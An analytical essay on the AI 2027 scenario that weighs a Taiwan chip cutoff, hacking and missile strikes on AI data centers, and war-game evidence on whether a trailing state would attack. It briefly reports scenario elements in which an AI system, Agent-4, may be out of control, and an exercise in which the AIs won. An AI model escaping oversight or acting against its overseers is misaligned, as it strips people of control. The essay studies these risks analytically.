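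In August 2025, Taiwan made virtually all of the advanced chips used for AI. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) doubted that the United States would achieve any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. The United States has since started to make some of these chips, but it can't yet finish them.

The missing step is advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory with very dense connections. AI chips require it. Saleem's *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* reported in July 2026 that TSMC had made some of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Arizona but was still flying them to Taiwan for packaging. According to *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026), the Taiwanese news agency CNA's summary of a *New York Times* article, TSMC does almost all of the world's advanced packaging, and the technique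 has left America more dependent on Taiwan than before.

TSMC's Arizona factory is also small compared with its operations in Taiwan. SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), which summarizes another *New York Times* article, cites estimates by chip industry analyst Handel Jones that the Arizona factory can produce about 30,000 wafers a month, while TSMC's Taiwanese factories produce 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers. That makes Arizona about 10–12% of TSMC's global supply. The factory uses a 4-nanometer process, roughly two generations behind Taiwan's best, and Taiwanese rules require TSMC's overseas factories to stay at least one generation behind.

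The older process is less of a handicap for AI than it sounds, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, use a 4-nanometer process. Dean expected the next family, Rubin, to need a 3-nanometer process, which TSMC plans to bring to Arizona by the third quarter of 2027.

In an emergency, America could also divert Arizona's wafers from phones to AI. Dean estimated that AI chips would need at most about 40% of TSMC's advanced wafer capacity by 2027, so a plant with 10–12% of the company's supply might meet a quarter of the demand. But the wafers would be of little use without somewhere to package them. In Dean's forecast, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than wafers, already limit how many AI chips the world can make.

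TSMC is trying to close this gap:

- Its second Arizona factory was due to start installing equipment in late 2026 and its third in September 2027, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.
- It has signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, a packaging company, to expand advanced packaging in Arizona, as Chen (2026), in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, reported in June.
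- It plans to open its own advanced packaging plant there by 2029, according to Brown (2026), in *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*.
- On December 4, 2026, it added $100 billion to the $265 billion it had already committed to the United States. Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, reports that the Phoenix site is to have 12 factories, at least two of them for packaging.

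These are large commitments, but most of the factories will come too late for a race that ends in 2027 or 2028. Until Arizona can package its own chips, a blockade of Taiwan would also stop most of the AI chips made in America. So the 80% loss in the example is probably too low for a near-term cutoff. If America lost all its new chips, its compute would be 18% below trend after three months and 61% below after fourteen.

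### What would happen to the factories

Taiwan's chips stop reaching America whether China blockades the island or invades it. But China's choice greatly affects how long the loss lasts and whether China gains any chips itself.

A blockade could leave the factories intact, though they would need imported materials to keep working. If the two sides settled after a few months, shipments could resume, and the long cutoff in the example would never happen. An invasion would be much harder to reverse, because fighting could destroy the factories and America couldn't replace them quickly. TSMC says it chose Phoenix in 2020 for its first advanced American factory, which opened only in late 2024.

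Taiwan might also disable its chip factories to keep them out of Chinese hands. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan would blow the factories up. The threat would probably not deter China, which wants Taiwan for political reasons that matter more to it than chips. Carrying it out would wreck Taiwan's main industry, could damage morale, and might weaken America's reasons to defend the island.

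They find sabotage more credible, because a chip factory is easy to ruin without demolishing it. Its lithography machines print extremely fine patterns with lasers and special mirrors, and contaminating either would disable the machine. Workers could also tamper with the photomasks, the plates that carry the chip designs. The head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau has said that even if China seized the golden hen, "it won't be able to lay golden eggs".

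Taiwan would find it hard to time the sabotage of its chip factories. If it acted early, it would cripple its own industry in a war it might still win, but if it waited too long, Chinese troops might prevent the sabotage. Yadav and Reason add that the government may not get to decide, since individual engineers could disable the machines on their own.

Taiwan could also evacuate the people who know how to run the factories. TSMC had about 73,000 employees at the time of the report, far too many to move, so the government would have to choose a much smaller group with rare skills to send abroad, perhaps to Japan or South Korea. That would work only if Taiwan held out long enough, and some of the evacuees might never come back.

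Even undamaged factories with willing staff would depend on foreign suppliers. The most important is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines and can't sell its most advanced models to China. The machines might not run properly for even a day without constant attention. Yadav and Reason think TSMC would probably fall behind the cutting edge eventually under Chinese occupation. But they don't expect other countries to keep up effective sanctions for long, so China might get the factories working again after some years.

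That could matter a great deal for China's economy, but it wouldn't help DeepCent in 2027.

### When an attack would pay

An attack in August 2027, when the hawks want to act, would come too late to affect the race much. In the race ending, it would delay America by about a week at most by the time OpenBrain has Agent-5. In the slowdown ending, the cutoff would have longer to take effect, but by February 2028 it would only have reduced OpenBrain's compute advantage from 5:1 to about 4:1. China would be at war, and DeepCent would still be far behind on chips.

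The hawks' best reply would be that nobody in Beijing knows in August 2027 how soon the race will end. If it lasted another two years, the same cutoff would leave America 64% below trend, enough to change the outcome. An attack therefore makes more sense for a leader who expects a long race. The hawks feel such urgency because they fear America will win within months, and that fear is a reason to look for something faster.

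An attack in mid-2026 would have had more than a year to take effect. But at that point the scenario's General Secretary has only just committed to the AI race. He would be starting a war over an advantage that was still modest, since OpenBrain's AIs are making its algorithmic progress about 50% faster. China can also still hope to catch up without a war by stealing OpenBrain's weights.

If superintelligence takes longer than in AI 2027, attacking Taiwan could remain worthwhile for China for a few more years, but the opportunity would shrink. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that America's plans to make more chips at home could encourage China to act while it can still cut off most of the supply. Cutting off the supply would become harder once Arizona can make and package large numbers of AI chips, which probably won't happen before about 2029 or 2030.

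Slower growth would have a similar effect. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in the world's AI compute will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, as the chip industry runs short of lithography machines. At that rate, a country that lost 80% of its new chips would have only 16% less compute than trend after a year, compared with 44% less at today's rate. America would have a much larger stock of installed chips, and China would have to keep up a blockade for years to do the same damage.

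## Can a hardened data center be stopped by hacking or by force?

Cutting off Taiwan's chips works too slowly to decide a race that may end within months. For faster results, a government would have to attack the data centers its rival is already using. In AI 2027, America tries to do this by hacking in February 2027 and asks for plans to do it by force in August. The hacking achieves little at first but a good deal later, and the plans for using force are not carried out.

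### Why the first cyberattacks fail

The President's retaliation for the theft of Agent-2 fails mainly because of how China has arranged its chips. The CDZ holds 40% of the country's AI compute behind an air gap, so attackers can't reach it directly over the internet. DeepCent has also divided the site internally, so an attacker who gets into one part doesn't automatically get into the next. China's other chips are easier to reach, but attacking them would hurt DeepCent less. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that in mid-2026 the chips outside the national project run ordinary services such as social media recommendations, and many are in small, scattered clusters.

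America also has little time to prepare. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, rates both companies' security on RAND's five-level scale. A level 4 site can withstand a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency, with about 100 people, a year of work and up to $10 million. A level 5 site can withstand a top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people, several years of work and up to $1 billion.

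Dean rates DeepCent's security at 3.4 in December 2026 and 4.2 in April 2027. These ratings measure resistance to theft rather than sabotage, but they suggest that a top-priority American operation could get into the CDZ in February 2027. However, such an operation would normally take years, and China only created the zone in mid-2026.

The attacks may also not fail completely. Kokotajlo and colleagues write only that they do no "serious, immediate damage", which does not rule out slower harm. Dean expects attackers to value secrecy at first, because a hidden bug can delay the other side's research for weeks or months.

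### How much later attacks slow DeepCent

In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25% in December 2027 and 40% by February 2028. Both figures include the slowdown from China's precautions, so the threat of an attack can slow DeepCent even when no attack gets through. For example, DeepCent has to test each dataset many times in case someone has tampered with it. It has to be especially careful because so much of its work depends on one site.

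Dean defines the slowdown as the fraction by which sabotage reduces a company's research progress multiplier. If DeepCent's multiplier would have been M without sabotage and is m with it, the slowdown is 1 − m/M.

The estimates start from how good each side's AIs are at hacking. Dean measures this with a "hacking horizon", which is the length of task an AI can complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a team of five top professionals. The December 2027 figures are based on the race ending, where OpenBrain has Agent-5.

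| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| DeepCent's hacking horizon | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| OpenBrain's advantage | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 4 times | 50 times |
| Slowdown of DeepCent | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown of OpenBrain | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

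To estimate how much of a slowdown a given hacking ability would cause, Dean relied partly on a poll of about ten people at a security forecasting session in January 2025. Respondents estimated how many times longer America's hacking horizon would have to be for sabotage to add a month to its lead within three months, a slowdown of about a third. The result was about 23 times, and Dean takes the poll to suggest an advantage of 10 to 50 times. OpenBrain has that advantage by December 2027 in the race ending, so a 40% slowdown there is consistent with the poll.

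It fits the slowdown ending much less well. In December 2027 of that branch, the two companies' AIs are about equally capable, and in February 2028 their multipliers are 200 and 150. If hacking ability rises with the multiplier as it does in Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's hacking horizon in February is only about 1.4 times DeepCent's. Dean expects a slowdown of just 10% in August 2027, even though OpenBrain's advantage is fourfold then. Most of the effect would therefore have to come from two other factors. OpenBrain's larger supply of compute would let it run many more hacking agents, and China's precautions would slow its work somewhat even against an equal opponent.

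Dean says many of the predictions are highly uncertain, and the supplement contains at least one error. A footnote's example implies that China slows OpenBrain by 10% in August 2027, but the table of estimates gives 3%. Dean also tentatively expects defense to gain the advantage during 2028, but in the slowdown ending American attacks become more effective early that year. The 25% and 40% are best read as informed guesses, and they are probably high for the branch where they appear.

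### What a slowdown does to a two-month lead

Suppose that OpenBrain is two months ahead and that, without sabotage, both companies would progress at the same speed. If sabotage slows DeepCent by a fraction s for t months, the lead becomes 2 + s × t months. Over half a year this gives:

| | 25% slowdown | 40% slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Progress DeepCent makes in six months, in months of normal progress | 4.5 | 3.6 |
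| OpenBrain's lead after six months | 3.5 months | 4.4 months |
| The same lead if sabotage also slows OpenBrain by 5% | 3.2 months | 4.1 months |
| Time DeepCent would then need to reach OpenBrain's current level, if only DeepCent is slowed and the attacks continue | 4.7 months | 7.3 months |

In the scenario, the slowdown builds gradually. If it rises steadily from 10% in August 2027 to 25% in December and 40% in February, it adds about 1.4 months to the lead over the half year. This is still far more than America would lose by mid-November if Taiwan's chips were cut off in August.

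An extra month or two would be most useful to a government that wanted to slow down for safety. In October 2027, the researchers and executives who oppose a slowdown assume that sabotage serious enough to allow one would probably require physical strikes. If the later estimates are right, hacking could have made up for part of the time lost to a slowdown.

The simple formula may understate the effect. AIs do most of the research by this point, so a company that builds its next AI late also does its later research more slowly. But DeepCent could copy ideas from a leader that was further ahead.

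Judging by the scenario's figures for February 2028, hacking could even decide who leads. If DeepCent's multiplier of 150 already includes a 40% slowdown from cyberattacks, it would be 250 without them, higher than OpenBrain's 200. If it doesn't include the slowdown, DeepCent's multiplier is only 90 after the attacks. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute OpenBrain's lead to its advantage in compute, but on the first reading OpenBrain would not lead without sabotage.

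### What Stuxnet achieved

The best-known case of sabotage across an air gap is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts believe the United States and Israel created it, though neither has officially admitted this. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm had to enter with people or equipment. It then made the centrifuges run at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings.

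The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors counted 4,920 centrifuges enriching uranium in mid-2009 and 3,772 at the end of January 2010, a drop of 23%. Ordinary breakdowns may explain some of the fall. The number had recovered to 4,816 by November 2010, about nine months after the low point.

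Iran produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009, even though it had fewer working centrifuges, because it got more out of those that remained. American officials reportedly believed that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but outside analysts doubted it. Stuxnet shows that an air gap can fail, but also that a project can continue despite considerable damage.

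DeepCent would find similar damage harder to absorb. Iran had installed thousands of centrifuges that it wasn't yet using, while DeepCent is short of chips and runs as many as it can. Nine months was also a short period in Iran's nuclear program, but in AI 2027, Agent-5 arrives nine months after Agent-2 is stolen.

The CDZ is also hard to isolate completely. It grows from 2 million to 5 million H100-equivalents between February and August 2027, so huge quantities of new equipment have to cross the air gap. OpenBrain's agents look for weaknesses like this in early 2028.

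But Stuxnet took a long time to prepare. Symantec, a security company, traced its development back to 2005, about four years before the main damage at Natanz. The attackers could study a plant whose basic equipment changed slowly, and its operators did not suspect a cyberattack. In February 2027 the CDZ is new and China has just stolen America's best model, so its security staff would expect retaliation. A quick success would be much more surprising than the failure the scenario describes. Superhuman hackers might shorten the preparation, but Agent-2 is still slightly worse at hacking than the best humans.

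### America's data centers as targets

By late 2025 in the scenario, OpenBrain's scattered campuses hold 2.5 million H100-equivalents and use 2 gigawatts of power. After the theft, OpenBrain closes most outside connections, but the campuses that train its models still need the fast links that let them work almost as one machine. OpenBrain can encrypt those links and monitor them more closely, but closing them would slow its research.

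The campuses also depend on power from regional grids, water or other cooling, and parts from abroad, none of which OpenBrain controls. America imports most of its large power transformers, for instance, and a replacement can take two years or more to arrive.

China may already have access to some of these services. In February 2024, American and allied security agencies reported that a Chinese state hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies were highly confident that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. The targets had little value for ordinary spying. China has denied involvement.

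Dean's estimates don't seem to account for this kind of access. Dean expects China to slow OpenBrain by at most 5%, mainly because DeepCent's AIs are worse at hacking. But human hackers got into American utilities years before the scenario's AI race began, and their access doesn't depend on the quality of China's models. If China were willing to cause blackouts, it might do more damage than Dean expects.

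Nobody outside government knows how much more access China has. An attacker with access to a utility's computers may not be able to keep the power off, and large data centers have backup generators. China would probably have to disrupt several regions at once to slow OpenBrain for long. Hospitals and households would lose power too, so America would treat the blackouts as an attack on the whole country. China could also lose its access by using it. These are good reasons for China to save that access for a war over Taiwan.

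AI could make such attacks more common. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that hacking would be among the first AI skills to matter in geopolitics, partly because AIs were improving quickly at coding. That doesn't mean AI could soon defeat a site like the CDZ. The danger is probably greater for organizations with ordinary security, which may include many of the utilities and suppliers that data centers need.

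Concentrating a project makes it easier to protect from hackers and easier to destroy with missiles. The two countries have made opposite choices:

| | China's CDZ | OpenBrain's campuses |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One site, with 60% of China's AI compute by August 2027 | Many sites across the United States |
| Network | An air gap and internal divisions | Fast links between campuses, with encryption and monitoring |
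| Power | A nuclear plant next door | Mostly regional grids |
| If one site fails | Most of the project stops | Other campuses can continue |
| Replacement computing power | Slow to obtain under export controls | The government can take over other American data centers |

China therefore has more reason to use hackers and spies, while America has more reason to consider bombing. Both governments roughly follow this pattern in AI 2027.

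### The Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers

When AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, an attack on a large commercial data center was still hypothetical. In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud computing company. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, reported for the Associated Press that two facilities in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby damaged another in Bahrain. AWS said that the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power, and that water used to fight fires caused further damage.

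The drones knocked out two of the three zones, or groups of data centers, in AWS's UAE region. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS physically separates its zones so that others can take over when one fails. That works well for ordinary breakdowns, but the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometers of one another, and a military attacker can hit several.

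Banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf had problems for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The data centers took far longer to repair. AWS immediately warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because the damage was physical, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. On April 30, AWS said that its UAE region still couldn't reliably support customers.

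More attacks and threats followed:

- On April 2, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026).
- On April 3, a general in the Guards threatened OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. He said that Iran would strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power plants and desalination facilities.
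- In July, the Guards claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the core of Amazon's Bahrain data center. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reported that they called it retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction. AWS's public status page did not confirm the attack at the time.

In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the three UAE zones. It could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to an Agence France-Presse story published by Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). AWS was still working on two other UAE sites. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would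 give an update in the coming months.

The UAE sites are better evidence of what drones can do than the Bahrain data center is. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the drones did, so the March drone attack alone may not explain its loss. But the UAE repairs don't show how quickly a company could rebuild in peacetime, because AWS was making them during a war.

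Physical force can clearly stop an ordinary data center for longer than the two or three months that separate OpenBrain and DeepCent. Small, cheap weapons were enough, because AWS had set up its fences, guards and alarms to keep out intruders. The buildings are also large and hard to hide. But most customers got their services running again elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. Amazon had 39 regions around the world, and losing most of two of them hardly affected the others.

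OpenBrain's campuses probably have the same strengths and weaknesses. Each might be easy to damage, but China would have to hit many of them, and they are much farther from China than Dubai is from Iran. The CDZ may be better protected, but DeepCent has nowhere comparable to move its work. The UAE has responded by considering underground data centers, and China might do something similar if it expected an American strike.

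Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified attacking these data centers by saying that Amazon supported the US military, and they used later strikes and threats to answer American attacks. Iran was not trying to stop an AI project, so the strikes provide little evidence about whether a state would start a war over AI. They do weaken the argument that striking data centers is unthinkable, since Iran has now done it openly more than once.

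### A strike on the CDZ

Even a completely successful strike would not put DeepCent out of the race. In August 2027, DeepCent has 60% of China's AI compute in the CDZ and uses another 15% elsewhere. If it lost the CDZ and got no replacement compute, it would have a fifth of its former compute. If China gave it every remaining AI chip in the country, it would have slightly more than half. The table applies the two rules from the Taiwan example, in which research speed depends either on the square root of compute or on compute itself.

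| | DeepCent keeps only its own other sites | DeepCent gets all of China's remaining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute left | 20% | 53% |
| Slowdown, square-root rule | 55% | 27% |
| Slowdown, proportional rule | 80% | 47% |
| Months added to a two-month lead over half a year | 3.3 to 4.8 | 1.6 to 2.8 |

If China reacted well, destroying its main data center might slow it no more than the hacking does in the slowdown ending. In practice, the result would probably fall between the two columns, because China couldn't easily combine many small clusters. Those clusters also lack the CDZ's defenses, so American hackers could do more damage to them. Replacing the lost chips would take about a year at the rate China had been adding them.

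DeepCent would keep its models after an American strike on the CDZ. Dean expects a leading model to take up about 8 terabytes in August 2027, which is small enough for China to store copies in many places. The strike would endanger people more than models, because China plans to house its best AI researchers at the CDZ. It might kill many of them at a time when AIs were taking over most of their work.

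An American strike on the CDZ would carry much greater political risks than Iran's drone attacks in the Gulf. Iran was already at war when it sent its drones, and neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. The United States would be starting a war with a nuclear power by attacking its mainland. Chinese commanders would have only minutes to decide whether the incoming missiles carried nuclear warheads and whether they were the start of an attempt to disarm China. Officials in AI 2027 already fear that AI could make such an attempt possible.

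Missiles aimed at the data center could also hit the nuclear plant at Tianwan or cut off the outside power that helps cool its reactors. A serious release of radiation could harm people far from the site. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, and on military targets near them, when many civilians could die. China is a party to the treaty, while the United States signed but never ratified it.

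The strike might also lead China to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* (2004), a Chinese military textbook, lists threats of conventional attack on nuclear power plants among the circumstances in which China might lower its threshold for nuclear deterrence. The textbook doesn't determine what China's leaders would decide, and Chinese policy may have changed since 2004. But an American president could not safely assume that China would treat the strike as an ordinary conventional attack.

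The President would be taking these risks to gain perhaps two to five months, while hacking would gain about one and a half to two and a half months by the scenario's estimates. A strike makes sense only if the few extra months would decide the race and the President knows that in time.

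## Would leaders see a decisive lead in time, and what would they do?

A leader who attacks to stop a rival's AI project has to know how far the rival has come, believe that it matters, and act while an attack can still change the outcome. In AI 2027, China's leaders know a lot about OpenBrain until August 2027 and have taken the AI race seriously since mid-2026, but they don't have enough time to act.

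### What Beijing knows, and when

In January 2027, China's many spies inside OpenBrain know as much about Agent-2 as the few dozen American officials the company has told. By May, new security clearances have removed all but one of the spies. The remaining spy is not a Chinese national, and Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the motive could be blackmail, sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, or a mistaken belief that the secrets are going to a different country.

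Even with one spy, China's government is better informed than Britain's. OpenBrain had agreed to show Britain's AI Safety Institute its models before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so it shows the institute nothing.

The last column of the table counts the months until December 2027, when OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in the race ending.

| 2027 | What Beijing learns | How | Months left |
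|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2's full capabilities | Spies | 11 |
| February | Agent-2 itself | Theft of the weights | 10 |
| May | OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets | The last spy | 7 |
| July | OpenBrain says it has human-level AI and sells a smaller version of Agent-3 | Public announcement | 5 |
| By August | Agent-3's capabilities and design, and the plans for Agent-4 | The last spy, before the arrest | 4 |
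| October | Agent-4 exists and may be out of control | The *New York Times* | 2 |
| November | America won't agree to a pause | Diplomacy | 1 |

After August, DeepCent is Beijing's best remaining evidence about OpenBrain. DeepCent's AIs make its research ten times faster in August, as OpenBrain's did in June, so Chinese leaders can see at home roughly what the Americans had two months earlier. That evidence becomes less useful as OpenBrain speeds up. In September, Agent-4 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 times faster, so a two-month lag equals more than eight years of progress at the ordinary pace.

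In AI 2027, American officials react slowly even with direct access to OpenBrain's AI. In March, OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human coders. By May, the President's advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3 and agree that human-level AI is probably imminent, but they disagree about what this means. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a research speedup of two or three times was easy to dismiss as the effect of good personal assistants. The White House grasps what is happening only in August, when the speedup is 25 times.

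If Chinese leaders had to see the same thing at DeepCent first, they would not believe it until October or November, about when OpenBrain finishes Agent-5. Instead, they reach the same conclusions as the White House in August. Their espionage partly explains this, but the timing still depends on a generous assumption about how much a government would risk on a single spy's reports.

Four months is too short for some of the options China's leaders discuss. The doves want to steal the weights again, but OpenBrain has closed many of its fast internet connections since the first theft, so copying the file the same way would now take more than three months. If the copying began in August, China would get Agent-3 in November at the earliest, when OpenBrain is already using Agent-5. China could try a more invasive operation, with 1,000 experts and a budget of about $1 billion, but American intelligence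 agencies are confident that they would notice the preparations.

The AI 2027 team considered having China steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well but decided against it, a choice one member later called a toss-up. The team thought OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft much harder. China was also only two or three months behind, so it had less to gain from a stolen model.

### Whether the real Beijing believes it

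AI 2027 assumes that China's leaders come to believe in superintelligence. There is little evidence about whether the country's real leaders believe in it, and much of that evidence is indirect.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined nine items about the scenario on Chinese-language platforms, most from April 4 to 7, 2025. The researchers searched news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and used an AI research tool to look for more. They found that many items left out China, DeepCent and the race between the US and China.

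The most prominent article appeared on WeChat and then on two mainstream news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. Its timeline summary jumped from early to late 2026, skipping the months in which China commits to the race, and then to March 2027, skipping the theft of Agent-2. Another writer presented the scenario as science fiction and could then mention model theft and even Taiwan, but that post had only 24 views two weeks later.

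The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the forecast drew more than 155,000 views. This doesn't fit the study's finding that few people engaged with the scenario. Many commenters complained of anti-China bias, and some suspected that the forecast was meant to influence American policy. A few wanted their government to "reunite with Taiwan" or take a harder line with the United States.

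The study suggests using censorship as a clue to official thinking. If Beijing saw human-level AI as a matter of national security, it might block foreign forecasts more consistently, tighten control of the discussion at home and promote its own account of China's ambitions. In April 2025, people in China could still open the AI 2027 website without special software, even though one of the scenario's endings includes the overthrow of the Communist Party. This might mean the government was not very concerned.

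The study acknowledges simpler explanations. Censors care most about material that could mobilize large numbers of people, and few people were reading this. Outsiders can't tell whether a writer, an editor or an official removed the references to China. A government could also take superintelligence very seriously without bothering to block an English-language website. The nine items, mostly by bloggers and video makers, are some evidence of what people felt safe publishing but almost none of what the leadership believed.

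The study also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who in November 2024 found no substantive proof that China was racing toward human-level AI. It cites an April 2025 debate, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, that favored the view that private companies were driving Chinese AI while officials concentrated on practical uses. ChinaTalk warned that this could change. Neither assessment contradicts AI 2027, in which the General Secretary doesn't commit to the race until mid-2026.

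By the summer of 2026 the United States and China were competing more openly. *Red Kraken*, an account of a July exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, says China had "just declared its intentions to dominate the United States in the AI race". But this is an American summary of China's position, and a country can try to dominate AI through its factories, apps and exports without expecting superintelligence. The summary also doesn't show whether Chinese officials think AI could threaten their nuclear deterrent, the belief most likely to make them consider an attack.

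The evidence is consistent with China competing hard in AI but not yet planning around a decisive lead. If so, American progress would have to change Chinese leaders' minds during the race, leaving them even less time to act than the leaders in the scenario.

### What players do when they are losing

War games can explore what leaders might do once they do believe it. The largest set of results comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build very powerful AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams: the American and Chinese governments, and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. It works like this:

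1. Each turn represents about two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides which AI research to pursue. It can keep either choice secret.
2. The facilitator resolves all the actions at once, taking into account each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength, and sometimes rolls dice.
3. Research moves the teams toward "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.
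4. A team that deploys such an AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

In "quite a few games", the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Many of the attacks were cyberattacks, but some games ended in conventional war and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. Attacks tended to come near the end, when the leader was close to success. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games.

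In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly for its chips, and took over TSMC's factories. This set American companies back significantly, and in some games China got the factories working for itself. Even so, Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that Taiwan mattered but usually didn't decide the outcome, because losing chips slowed AI development without stopping it. The scenario's own compute figures imply roughly the same.

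AI 2027 resembles these games until its last few months. In both, the two sides steal each other's research, American and Chinese companies side with their governments, and negotiations start late. When players portrayed the two countries' leaders more realistically, the race often led to last-minute talks, which usually failed for lack of time. China's offer of a treaty also fails in the scenario's race ending. An attack would have been a likely next step in many of the games, but China does nothing in the scenario.

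China was also more likely to use physical force when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. In AI 2027, the leaked memo about Agent-4 gives Beijing a similar reason to worry.

Running the games made the three facilitators much more worried about a war over AI. They came to think the losing side would probably feel justified in attacking unless an earlier treaty had guaranteed its independence. Once one side is about to win, it is too late to build the trust that such a treaty requires.

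The AI Futures Project's own exercises are closer to AI 2027, which drew on them. The scenario doesn't report how many included an attack on Taiwan or a data center, but one player has described two of the exercises, and they make an unusually clean comparison.

In the first game, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the player expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. The AIs easily won the second game, in which China was the competent and worried government and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable.

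China failed because it had little to bargain with. The United States expected to win the race if talks broke down, so it had no need to compromise, whereas China would have accepted almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back China's proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. China also had little time, since the exercise began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively and wanted to see it push for a deal earlier.

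This is roughly what happens in the race ending of AI 2027, where Beijing is frightened, offers concessions and gets nothing. The exercise suggests that better diplomacy might not have been enough for the General Secretary, because a Chinese government without a credible threat may have no way to make America stop.

In the same game, conventional missiles destroyed data centers and removed much of the world's computing power, a possibility that AI 2027 leaves out. The player who described the game didn't say who fired them. Taiwan then became even more important, because each month's new chips were a larger share of what remained. If strikes destroyed half of the world's AI chips, for instance, a month of Taiwanese production would be twice as large relative to the remaining stock. An attack on data centers could therefore give both sides a new reason to fight over Taiwan.

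### How Beijing might use force against Taiwan

*A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (Michaels and Williams, 2025) describes an exercise in which 25 experts planned a campaign against Taiwan as if they were advising Beijing. Most American war games about Taiwan instead begin with a Chinese invasion and study how to defeat it. The experts met for two days at Syracuse University in August 2025. Most were based in the United States, and about half had expertise in the Chinese military or the Communist Party. The group included former American and British officials.

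Three plans caused the most debate:

- China fires a limited number of missiles at Taiwan and then delivers an ultimatum.
- China escalates step by step but never attacks American forces.
- China begins by crippling American forces in the region, leaving Taiwan isolated.

Before the exercise, most participants assumed that China would start with a surprise attack on American forces. Once they took Beijing's side, they saw little sense in this, because America might stay out of a war if it was not attacked. The plan they found most plausible combined precision strikes on Taiwan's military with generous surrender terms, including local autonomy and the survival of Taiwan's democratic institutions. They doubted that Taiwan would trust such an offer after China's crackdown in Hong Kong.

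The participants also thought Chinese planners would be cautious. China's army has not fought a major war since 1979 and has never carried out a large amphibious assault. An invasion would also need weeks or months of preparations visible to other countries. The group therefore leaned toward plans that would let China back down if things went badly and try again at a better time.

That preference might not hold in an AI race. A Chinese leader who expected America to have superintelligence by December 2027 could not expect a better time to act later. The participants disagreed about whether China had to act within the decade or could wait, but they all assumed that Beijing could plan in years, and none of their arguments involved AI.

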